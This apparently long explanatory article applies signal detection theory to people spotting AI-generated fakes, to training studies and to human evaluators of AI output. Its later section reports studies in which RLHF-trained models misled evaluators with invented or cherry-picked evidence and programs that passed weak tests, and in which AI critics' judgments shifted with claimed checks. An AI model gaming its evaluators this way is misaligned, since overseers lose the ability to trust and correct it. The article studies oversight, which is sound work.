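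*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. In its first study, 2,203 students rated 200 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2, from 1 ("fake") to 10 ("real"). The variances of the ratings for real and AI faces had a ratio of 0.90, so their standard deviations differed by only about 5%. In a second study, with 1,901 students and 70 videos, the ratio was 1.34, a difference of about 15%. The paper doesn't state whether the ratings for real or AI items varied more in either study.

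Both differences are smaller than the 25% in the worked example. But the spread of ratings is only a rough guide, because people use rating scales differently and a scale that stops at 10 compresses differences among the strongest impressions. The researchers had also removed AI faces with visible errors, which may have made the remaining ones more alike.

For now, a narrower AI curve is a possibility to test, and not an established explanation of any training result.

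### Measuring discrimination without assuming equal spread

Confidence ratings let researchers check the assumption. They provide several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, which form a straight line when plotted on z scales if both groups of impressions follow bell curves. Landy explains that the slope of this line, S, equals the standard deviation for real items divided by the one for AI items. A slope of 1 therefore means equal spread, and the worked example would give 1.33. Researchers can then use the slope to calculate:

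d_a = √[2/(1 + S²)] × [z(H) − S × z(F)]

In the worked example, d_a is 1.13 at both cut-offs, so the false gain disappears. Levi and colleagues estimate S separately for each person, which requires each person to judge many items and use enough of the rating scale. They excluded 269 of their original 1,485 participants for using too few ratings. Errors in the estimated slopes explain why false results rose to 14.6% in the largest experiments, so the researchers recommend more trials or a stricter significance test.

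Another option is the area under the ROC curve, which the re-analysis of fake-news games used. It depends on the whole curve, while d′ from yes-or-no answers depends on a single point. For the faces in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, the average area was 0.53, slightly above chance. When the researchers reduced the ratings to verdicts, people called 31% of the AI faces and 33% of the real ones fake, which is slightly below chance. But Levi and colleagues note that the popular version of the area, which doesn't assume any shape for the curves, can still change when only bias changes.

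Kamali and colleagues may already have the data needed to estimate the slope before and after training. They asked analysts for a verdict and a five-point confidence rating on every image, which together form a ten-step scale from "certainly real" to "certainly AI".

Side-by-side tasks avoid the problem more simply because viewers don't apply a general cut-off. In the worked example, the viewer would pick the AI face in 79% of pairs both before and after the lesson. In the results from Gray and colleagues, side-by-side gains were a little over half of the single-item gains. If the spread of AI faces were 0.75 and false alarms stayed the same, the side-by-side gain would be only about 15% smaller than the single-item gain, so unequal spread can't account for most of the gap.

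Researchers can also shift bias on purpose and check whether d′ changes. Laubrock did this with language models by reversing the order of the two answers and by stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. A training study could include an untrained group that hears only that most of the items are fake. Any rise in that group's d′ would suggest that the measure can mistake a shift in bias for a gain in discrimination.

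Bray and colleagues came close to this check when they showed one group 20 labelled AI faces without explaining any flaws. False alarms rose by 8 points, but d′ rose by only 0.03. A spread of 0.75 would have produced a false gain of about 0.07, but the scores are too noisy to distinguish 0.03 from 0.07.

### Treating people and images as samples

A study with thousands of judgments may still include only a few dozen faces. If the lesson happens to suit those faces, testing more people will make the result look more certain without showing that it applies to others. Samara recommends a model that treats both people and items as random samples, and warns that ignoring this structure can make estimates look too precise. For a training study, the model could be:

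z(probability of answering "AI") = α + βA + γT + δAT + person + item

A is 1 for AI items and 0 for real ones, and T is 1 after training and 0 before. The person and item terms allow some people to answer "AI" more readily and some images to look more artificial. A fuller model would also let discrimination vary between people, and the effect of training vary between both people and images. The change in d′ is δ, and the change in c is −(γ + δ/2).

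This model still assumes equal spread, so it doesn't correct the error in the worked example. *A Hierarchical Signal Detection Model* (Lages, 2023) drops that assumption and can estimate the unequal spread accurately if the sample is large enough, but it assumes that people's discrimination and criterion vary independently.

### Perfect scores and group averages

d′ can't be calculated directly when someone catches every fake or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. One common correction adds half a trial to each of the four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances. Landy shows that this barely changes an ordinary score, lowering one example from 1.169 to 1.147. It changes perfect scores much more. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, one model that caught every AI portrait had a d′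 of 5.50 without the correction and 3.41 with it.

The correction also makes the highest possible d′ depend on the length of the test. A perfect score gives a d′ of about 3.4 with ten real and ten AI items, and 5.2 with 100 of each. On short tests, the correction can also make a shift in bias look like a gain in discrimination. Suppose a person with a true d′ of 1 and a strong lean towards "real" (c = 1) judges ten items of each kind. Their corrected d′ would average 0.85 over many tests. If a lesson removed only the lean, the average would rise to 0.98.

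Calculating d′ from a group's average hit and false-alarm rates can also produce a false gain. If two people each have a d′ of 1, but one has a c of 1 and the other a c of −1, their average hit rate is 62% and their average false-alarm rate is 38%, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. If training moves both people's c to 0, the group's d′ rises to 1.00 although neither person's d′ has changed.

Training may well make people's criteria more alike. Among the ordinary viewers tested by Gray and colleagues, the standard deviation of c was 0.52 without training and 0.30 with it. This difference didn't distort their d′ scores, because they calculated d′ separately for each person. But if d′ were calculated from group averages, a similar change would raise the estimate from about 0.89 to 0.96 even if each person's true d′ stayed at 1. The estimates for Bray, Rehman, Chen and their colleagues could include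 a false gain of this kind, but it would probably be small because their d′ values were mostly below 1.

### Practice, group differences and chosen images

Even a perfect measure of discrimination can't show what caused a gain. It could come from practice, as in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, or from existing differences between separately recruited groups, as in the one by Gray and colleagues.

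Growns and colleagues' work on fingerprint training shows how a comparison without a pre-test can mislead. In one experiment, people also matched faces, and the trained group had an average d′ of 2.43 on this task, compared with 1.89 for the untrained group (p = 0.004). But the trained group didn't improve reliably more than the untrained group from pre-test to final test (p = 0.43). With only a final test, a difference of about half a standard deviation could have looked like a gain from the training.

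The choice of images affects how much a lesson can help. If researchers discard AI faces with obvious errors, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did, people trained to look for flaws have fewer to find. If researchers pick faces that show the errors taught in the lesson, the training may look more useful than it would be with other images. Gray and colleagues left out faces with hats and glasses, which made their test images comparable but less like the ones people see online.

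Participants can do better on test images that also appear in the lesson simply by remembering them. Five of the 97 images in Kamali and colleagues' experiment appeared in both. The researchers got a similar result when they excluded those images, but they used the regression that confounded image difficulty with training. The overlap probably matters little, because only 129 of the 2,544 judgments involved those images. Repeating the d′ analysis without them would show whether it affected the result.

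### When a change in bias is not significant

A non-significant change in c doesn't show that bias stayed the same. Kamali and colleagues write that training did not make analysts label more images as fake, but their figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in c of roughly −0.32 to 0.08. The data are therefore compatible with no shift or with one almost as large as in the experiments by Gray and colleagues. Growns and colleagues likewise conclude that training had "no impact" on bias in face matching, although their interval runs from −0.21 to 0.15.

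To show that bias hardly changed, researchers need to decide in advance how large a shift would matter and then collect enough data to rule out a shift that large. They should do the same for false alarms.

### What a training study needs to report

To show whether training improved discrimination, a study should report:

- hit and false-alarm rates before and after training, for both the trained group and an untrained group
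- d′ and c calculated for each person, with confidence intervals for the changes, the sign convention for c and any correction for perfect scores
- the slope of the ROC curve from confidence ratings, or results from a side-by-side task
- how the researchers assigned people to groups, and what each group did and heard about the share of fakes
- how they chose the images, which ones they rejected, and whether any appeared in the lesson
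- an analysis that treats both people and images as samples
- the smallest changes in bias and false alarms that they considered important before they saw the results

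## When is a shift in response bias itself an improvement?

A shift in response bias improves people's decisions when it moves their criterion closer to the best one for the setting, which depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, describe two separate ways to improve a diagnosis: making it more accurate, and making sure that finding more true cases doesn't bring too many false alarms. Similarly, a course on AI fakes can help people by raising d′ or by moving c closer to its best value.

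### The best criterion

Suppose an item leaves a viewer with an impression of strength *x*, measured from the midpoint between the real and AI curves. The viewer should answer "AI" if the expected cost of missing a fake exceeds the expected cost of rejecting a real item:

P(AI | x) × (cost of a miss) > P(real | x) × (cost of a false alarm)

By Bayes' rule, this is true when AI items produce that impression more than β* times as often as real items do, where

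β* = (share of real items / share of AI items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the two bell curves are equally wide, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at *x* is d′ × x. The best criterion is therefore:

c* = ln(β*) / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives a more general version that also includes the rewards for correct answers.

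If d′ is 1, half the items are fake, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, β* is 1 and c* is 0. If only 10% of items are fake, β* rises to 9 and c* to about 2.2. A viewer with that criterion flags about 4% of the fakes and almost none of the real items, and is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who always answers "real". If a miss is also nine times as harmful as a false alarm, c* returns to 0.

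Better discrimination makes flagging more worthwhile. If d′ is 2, 10% of items are fake and both kinds of error are equally bad, the optimal criterion c* is only 1.1. A viewer who uses that criterion catches 46% of the fakes and wrongly flags about 2% of the real items.

### How many flagged items are really fake?

Suppose the class from the opening example judges 10,000 photographs, of which 1% are fake. If its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, it flags the following numbers.

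| | Fakes flagged | Real photographs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 50 | 2,970 | 1.7% |
| After a lesson that only adds suspicion | 70 | 4,950 | 1.4% |
| After a lesson that only improves discrimination | 60 | 2,138 | 2.7% |

The lesson in suspicion catches 20 more fakes but wrongly flags 1,980 more real photographs, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Doubling d′ helps, but over 97% of the flags are still wrong. The class would need a d′ of about 2.8 to catch 60% of the fakes with half of its flags correct.

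The same arithmetic applies to real courses. If a course raises both hits and false alarms, it reduces the total cost of mistakes when:

(rise in hits) / (rise in false alarms) > β*

The next table uses this rule to estimate how common fakes must be for each course to reduce total mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally.

| Training | Change in hits | Change in false alarms | Fewer mistakes if fakes exceed |
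|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire and colleagues | +22 points | +21 points | 49% |
| Rehman and colleagues | +21 points | +15 points | 42% |
| Bray and colleagues, advice and reminders | +17 points | +8 points | 32% |
| Chen and colleagues | +19 points | +5 points | 20% |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | +20 points | +3 points | 13% |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | +23 points | −2 points | any share |

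If 1% of faces were fake, the course tested by Rehman and colleagues would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 71 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the ordinary viewers tested by Gray and colleagues, the ratio is about 15. These estimates assume that people keep the criterion they used in the laboratory, where half the faces were fake, but experiments with rarer fakes suggest that they may not.

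### Deepfakes under ordinary viewing conditions

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested about 180 people in each of five conditions. In the baseline condition, people judged silent 12-second videos of faces, half of them deepfakes, with no time limit. The other conditions each changed one thing:

- **Low prevalence:** only 20% of the videos were fake.
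- **Brief presentation:** each video lasted two seconds.
- **Divided attention:** people also counted the odd digits in a string of numbers shown on the video.
- **Noisy video:** heavy compression blurred the picture.

| Condition | Deepfakes called fake | Real videos called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Low prevalence | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Brief presentation | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
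| Divided attention | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Noisy video | 66% | 40% | about 0.65 | −0.08 |

The paper prints a d′ of 4.57 for noisy video, but the hit and false-alarm rates show that this is a misprint.

Hits fell in every condition, but for different reasons. Divided attention and noisy video reduced discrimination, low prevalence reliably changed only the criterion, and brief presentation affected both. The effect of divided attention may depend on the second task. In a study of 30 people, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) found that a light mental load did not generally impair detection of fake voices, and that a second stimulus could help.

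The shift under low prevalence made people more accurate, although Josephs and colleagues treat the lower hit rate as greater susceptibility to deepfakes. With 20% fakes, the rates in the table give an accuracy of 78%, whereas the baseline rates would have given 72%. People could have shifted even further toward answering "real", because c* in this condition was about 1.16 if both mistakes were equally bad.

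People often shift their criterion less than would be best. Locke and Robinson describe a task that paid four times as much for recognising a high tone as for recognising a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, but the average was −0.13 among people without mood or anxiety symptoms and 0.05 among people with them. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* also reports shifts that were too small in every condition.

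When fakes are easy to recognise, people can adjust to fakes being rare without missing a much larger share of them. Josephs and colleagues showed other participants deepfakes in which software had exaggerated the visible flaws, making the faces ripple and warp. These participants caught 95% of the fakes whether fakes made up half of the videos or a fifth, with a d′ of about 3.8 in both cases.

### Why people miss rare targets

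Psychologists have studied the same problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter, with no reliable change in d′. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

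The shift was also almost one standard deviation larger in studies where people learned after every trial whether they were right. People probably learn from this feedback how rare the targets are. In a face-matching study by Papesh and colleagues, people missed mismatched faces more often when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more items as members of a category as true examples became rarer.

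Josephs and colleagues gave feedback after every video, so their participants could notice that fakes were rare. People online seldom learn whether a photograph was real. Someone who has just taken a course in which half the photographs were fake may therefore keep expecting that many fakes, and reject too many real photographs for longer than the laboratory results suggest.

A stricter criterion can be a serious mistake when misses do serious harm, as in airport security. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by scattering probe trials with known targets through the task and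 giving feedback on them. People missed fewer rare targets without changing their criterion, apparently because they directed their attention better. But the benefit depended on how often the same target had appeared in the probes, so a similar scheme for deepfakes might help only with familiar kinds.

### The cost of distrusting real material

False alarms can harm other people as well as the viewer. A viewer who wrongly dismisses a genuine recording of a politician loses little personally, but if many people do this, the politician escapes blame. The criterion that suits each viewer may therefore produce too many false alarms for the public as a whole.

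Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend". The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, summarises their argument that false denials become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the denial as an inference, with its credibility depending on people's estimate of how common fakes are. On this account, a course that exaggerates the prevalence of fakes helps liars even if it also improves discrimination.

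Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. For written reports, these denials raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

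Denials worked much less well against video, with no reliable gain in three of four tests. The exception came in the later of two experiments, when more participants had heard of deepfakes. Greater awareness might explain it, but the experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong. Denials did not generally reduce trust in the media, and Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. None of the experiments trained people to spot fakes, so they can't show whether training makes false denials more persuasive.

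The evidence that training reduces belief in real material is more direct. Several lessons on spotting flaws led people to reject more real photographs, and people who played Bad News trusted true news less. Deepfakes may have a similar effect without any training. *Diverse Misinformation* (Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which deepfakes more often left people uncertain than deceived them, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

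Warnings might do less damage if they included how common fakes were. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a British study in which researchers told one group that at least one of five videos would be manipulated. Unlike a general warning about deepfakes, that information helps a viewer choose a criterion.

Verifiable signatures on genuine recordings would reduce the need to judge by eye. If forgers couldn't copy the signatures, politicians could no longer plausibly call a signed recording fake. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that genuine recordings without a signature would become easier to deny.

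### When more caution helps

Untrained people often lean towards answering "real", so making them more suspicious could correct that bias. Viewers in the study by Arisoy and colleagues accepted 88% of genuine clips and just over a quarter of manipulated ones as real, which gives a c of about 0.27. Chen and Goh recorded 108 missed deepfakes and 82 false alarms among equal numbers of fake and real videos, for a c of about 0.11.

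But correcting such a mild bias helps very little when fakes are common and both mistakes are equally serious. Moving c to 0 would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point in either study. It would lower accuracy from about 41% to 40% for the untrained ordinary viewers Gray and colleagues tested. Their d′ was negative, so answering "AI" more often would have added more false alarms than hits.

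Caution is much easier to justify when missing a fake is expensive and checking is cheap. Suppose an employee receives phone requests to transfer money, and one call in 1,000 uses a fake voice. Missing a fake costs $20,000, while calling back on a known number costs $5 of the employee's time. If the employee detects fake voices as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game, relying on that judgment costs an average of about $7.55 per call, compared with $5 for calling back every time.

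The best criterion in this example, about −1.5, reduces the average cost only a little further, to $4.75, and the employee still has to call back after 85% of genuine calls. A rule to check every request therefore gets most of the benefit without any training in detection.

The answer changes if suspicion leads straight to an accusation. Suppose 5% of essays are AI-written and a false accusation does ten times as much harm as a miss. A teacher who discriminates no better than the inexperienced readers Russell and colleagues tested (d′ of about 0.1) should never accuse a student based on an essay alone. A teacher as good as the frequent users (d′ of about 3.3) should use a c of about 1.6, which would catch about half of the AI essays and falsely accuse fewer than one honest student in 1,000.

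## What follows for people who evaluate AI outputs they cannot tell apart?

People who approve, reject or rate AI output usually know that a model wrote it. Unlike people who look for AI fakes, they have to decide whether the code, answer or report is good enough to use. Signal detection theory works for this task too, but the numbers from the experiments on fakes don't apply to it, because being able to recognise AI writing doesn't mean being able to find the errors in it. Someone who recognises AI writing at once may still miss a wrong drug dose in it.

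*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which healthcare workers judged both the authorship and the accuracy of the same replies to patients. They correctly identified 73% of the replies written by GPT-3.5 and 50% of those written by doctors, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 for authorship. Their accuracy ratings didn't differ reliably between GPT-3.5's replies and the doctors'. Judging by those ratings, knowing who wrote a reply would have been little help in finding inaccurate ones.

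For an evaluator, a hit is flagging a faulty output, and a false alarm is flagging a sound one. A positive c means the evaluator leans towards approving outputs.

### How much does a verdict tell anyone?

The difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, H − F, measures how much an evaluator's verdict depends on the quality of the output. It changes with the criterion as well as with d′, so it reflects how informative the verdicts are at the criterion the evaluator actually uses. If d′ is 0, H equals F at every criterion, and the verdict carries no information about quality.

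Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. The table shows what five evaluators would do with them.

| d′ | c | H − F | Outputs approved | Faulty share of approved outputs | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 20% | 400 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 159 | 20% | 673 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 559 | 14% | 321 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.12 | 202 | 10% | 619 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 705 | 5% | 127 |

With a d′ of 0, the more suspicious evaluator approves fewer outputs, but a fifth of those approved are still faulty. Rejecting outputs at random would do just as well. With a d′ of 0.5, H − F is at most about 0.20, and it falls to about 0.12 when the criterion moves to −1. The evaluator then catches 59 more faults but rejects 298 more sound outputs, so the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a faulty output does at least about five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

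Developers also use people's ratings to train models. If an approved output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then:

average reward for a sound output = 1 − F

average reward for a faulty output = 1 − H

advantage of a sound output = H − F

Ratings from an evaluator with a d′ of 0 therefore don't train the model to produce sound outputs, however strict the evaluator is. A small advantage for sound outputs can still be useful, because averaging many ratings removes random mistakes. At a d′ of 0.5, it takes roughly 50 ratings of each kind of output to make the average advantage twice its standard error if c is 0, and about 75 if c is −1. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that evaluators share. If they all find a certain kind of fault convincing, more ratings will only train the model to produce it more reliably.

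### Oversight as a detection task

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the human oversight that many laws and guidelines require for high-risk AI systems. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect the system's errors, and that researchers should measure people's ability to detect errors separately from their tendency to report them. Their framework doesn't show how well real overseers perform, but it helps identify the remedy. An overseer with a low d′ needs better evidence or more skill, while one who sees the problems but rarely reports them may only need different instructions or incentives.

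The framework covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To count hits and false alarms for unfairness, researchers must first choose a standard of fairness. If two overseers hold different standards, one could count flagging a loan decision as a hit while the other counts it as a false alarm. A low d′ might then reflect a disagreement about fairness, even if both overseers noticed everything relevant.

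According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), people must notice the relevant cues to monitor AI successfully, and a badly designed interface, too little time or a lack of training can keep them from doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't ensure better outcomes. Training that person may not be enough either, since *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent.

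### How many faulty outputs do evaluators catch?

An early warning came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. The researchers used it to train small models, now long outdated, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. They approved between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers before RLHF and between 65% and 70% afterwards.

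The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, so they had no reason to become more lenient towards the trained one. Its outputs had become more convincing. Wrong answers came with invented or cherry-picked evidence, and faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote for them. But the share of wrong outputs that people approve isn't enough to determine whether d′ fell, because correct outputs may also have become more convincing.

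More recent experiments provide enough data to estimate both discrimination and response bias. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge LLM-written assertions, short statements that check whether a function has returned a correct result. Half of the assertions were wrong.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to a chatbot. Each person got four questions, and the chatbot's initial answer was right for three of them. People chose the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot was initially wrong. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies they rejected about 18% of its correct initial answers.

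In the third experiment of *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 AI answers to reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had added a wrong conclusion and left the steps before it unchanged.

| Experiment | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 26% | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
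| Recchia and colleagues | 37.5% | 18% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Friedman and colleagues, short answers | 24.5% | 28.5% | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.63 |
| Friedman and colleagues, medium answers | 54.2% | 18.9% | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Friedman and colleagues, long answers | 30.7% | 20.5% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Evaluators leaned towards approving in every row. Removing this bias (setting c to 0) would have increased H − F in the first two experiments, but only to about 0.24, so most of the problem was weak discrimination. The programmers' confidence in their judgments averaged roughly 4 out of 5 for both right and wrong assertions, so it was little help in identifying their mistakes.

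Friedman and colleagues conclude that medium-length answers help people catch errors. That is possible, but each length category contained only about five answers, and on average two or three of those could have had an error. The errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot.

People who know the subject can also miss many errors when editing a draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't deal with the errors adequately. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate d′ from it. In a newsroom case study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), editors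 found 15 major errors in journalists' video drafts. An AI tool had introduced 11 of them, which the journalists had accepted and filmed.

### Comparing outputs side by side

Having evaluators choose between two outputs removes the effect of a general tendency to approve, and it also makes better use of weak discrimination. With a d′ of 0.5, an evaluator prefers the sound output to the faulty one in about 64% of pairs and the faulty one in about 36%, a difference of 28 percentage points. With single verdicts, H − F is at most 20 points. However, the evaluator has to read twice as much for each decision.

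Discrimination itself may improve when evaluators compare two outputs that answer the same question, because the differences are easier to notice. They stood out when Mai and colleagues' listeners heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence. Similarly, if two programs give different results for the same input, an evaluator knows exactly where to look.

But the better of two outputs may still be faulty, and evaluators can consistently prefer the wrong one when it is confident or well presented. Wen and colleagues trained one question-answering model using choices made on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. That model also became more convincing without becoming much more accurate, and evaluators' approval of its wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%.

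A related idea is to show evaluators an argument for each possible answer, as Recchia and colleagues did for half of their participants before the conversation with the chatbot. These participants did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but the arguments seem to have made them less willing to follow it in general. They moved less towards its answer, and there was no reliable sign that they got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which resembles a shift in response bias. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and accepting every initial answer from the chatbot would have given 75%.

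### Pooling several evaluators

How much pooling raises d′ depends on how often evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* evaluators have the same d′ and average their impressions, and the random errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ. The d′ of the group is then:

group d′ = d′ × √[n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

Five evaluators who each have a d′ of 0.5 reach a combined d′ of about 1.12 if their errors are independent, but only 0.65 if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of evaluators could exceed 0.71.

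When evaluators vote, the number of votes needed to flag an output sets the group's criterion. If five programmers as good as those tested by Kaufman and Murali voted independently, a majority would flag only 48% of the wrong assertions, slightly fewer than one programmer, but false alarms would fall from 26% to 11%. Flagging an assertion when at least two of the five objected would catch 80% of the wrong ones but raise false alarms to 39%. Both rules give a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 0.62 for one programmer, so an organisation that worries mainly about missed errors would do better with the two-vote rule than with a majority.

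Majority voting improves accuracy less than it would if raters' errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. With five independent raters and equally difficult sentences, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

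The benefit of majority voting also depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared individuals' answers with majority votes on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Majorities got 49.9% right overall and individuals 43.5%. On the three deception tests, voting raised accuracy by 5.5 points on one, made no difference on another and lowered it by 1.6 points on the third.

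Pooling evaluators' judgments can't make up for evidence that none of them has. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts and tried to tell whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 responses in which the system had complied. The researchers designed the task to be difficult, and the volunteers had only the text to judge from.

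An organisation can also combine people with an AI evaluator. Jain and colleagues used the AI's rating when it was confident and the human majority's rating when it wasn't. People rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and on those they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar arrangement. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and those questions couldn't be identified from the AI's confidence.

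### AI-written critiques and evidence

An assistant that checks the output can help evaluators when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Researchers often call the resulting errors over-reliance and under-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested prompts meant to make people think before accepting AI plans and drafts, uses "over-reliance" for missed errors (the evaluator's misses) and "under-reliance" for unnecessary doubts about correct work (the evaluator's false alarms).

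Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of a fact-checking assistant against no assistance, focusing on sentences where the AI was unsure. Only one version reliably improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. That version showed search results and quotations from websites but gave no reasoning or verdict.

People who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. With wrong verdicts as the signal to detect, d′ rose from about 0.85 to 1.18. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, accuracy rose to 86% where it was right but fell reliably below that of unassisted people where it was wrong. Showing two arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this over-reliance but didn't help people when the assistant was right.

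As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the full explanation with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some of that improvement may have come from familiarity, since the researchers reused the sentences.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations, again on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they weren't, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People mostly benefited by adopting good suggestions, which helps them answer questions but does little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

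Explanations written by the model that produced the output can be even less helpful. In Kaufman and Murali's study, comments describing what each assertion did gave programmers no overall benefit. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, and more confident with poor comments than with none.

AI critics also have response biases. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 12 current models reviewed hardware code. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but their rejection rates for correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a critic's criterion can depend on how the work is presented. They asked five models to check restaurant recommendations, some accompanied by an account of the checks that another model claimed to have made. The critics caught almost every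 error in all conditions, but the most susceptible critic's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed.

An evaluator who accepts every criticism from such a critic will reject a lot of sound work. In routine use, even a helpful critic raises many false alarms when errors are uncommon. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found that 14.6% of 800 consecutive reports contained errors and that 56.5% of the AI's flags were correct. Human reviewers still worked faster with the flags than without them. AI reviewers of scientific papers did better on a related measure in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), where fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms of papers without planted errors were clearly false.

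A detailed critique can also draw attention away from faults it doesn't mention. In a feasibility study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), such critiques influenced which problems human supervisors considered. People evaluating a critic should therefore plant some errors that the critic misses, and check whether reviewers find fewer of them with the critique than without it.

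### Tests and records of the work

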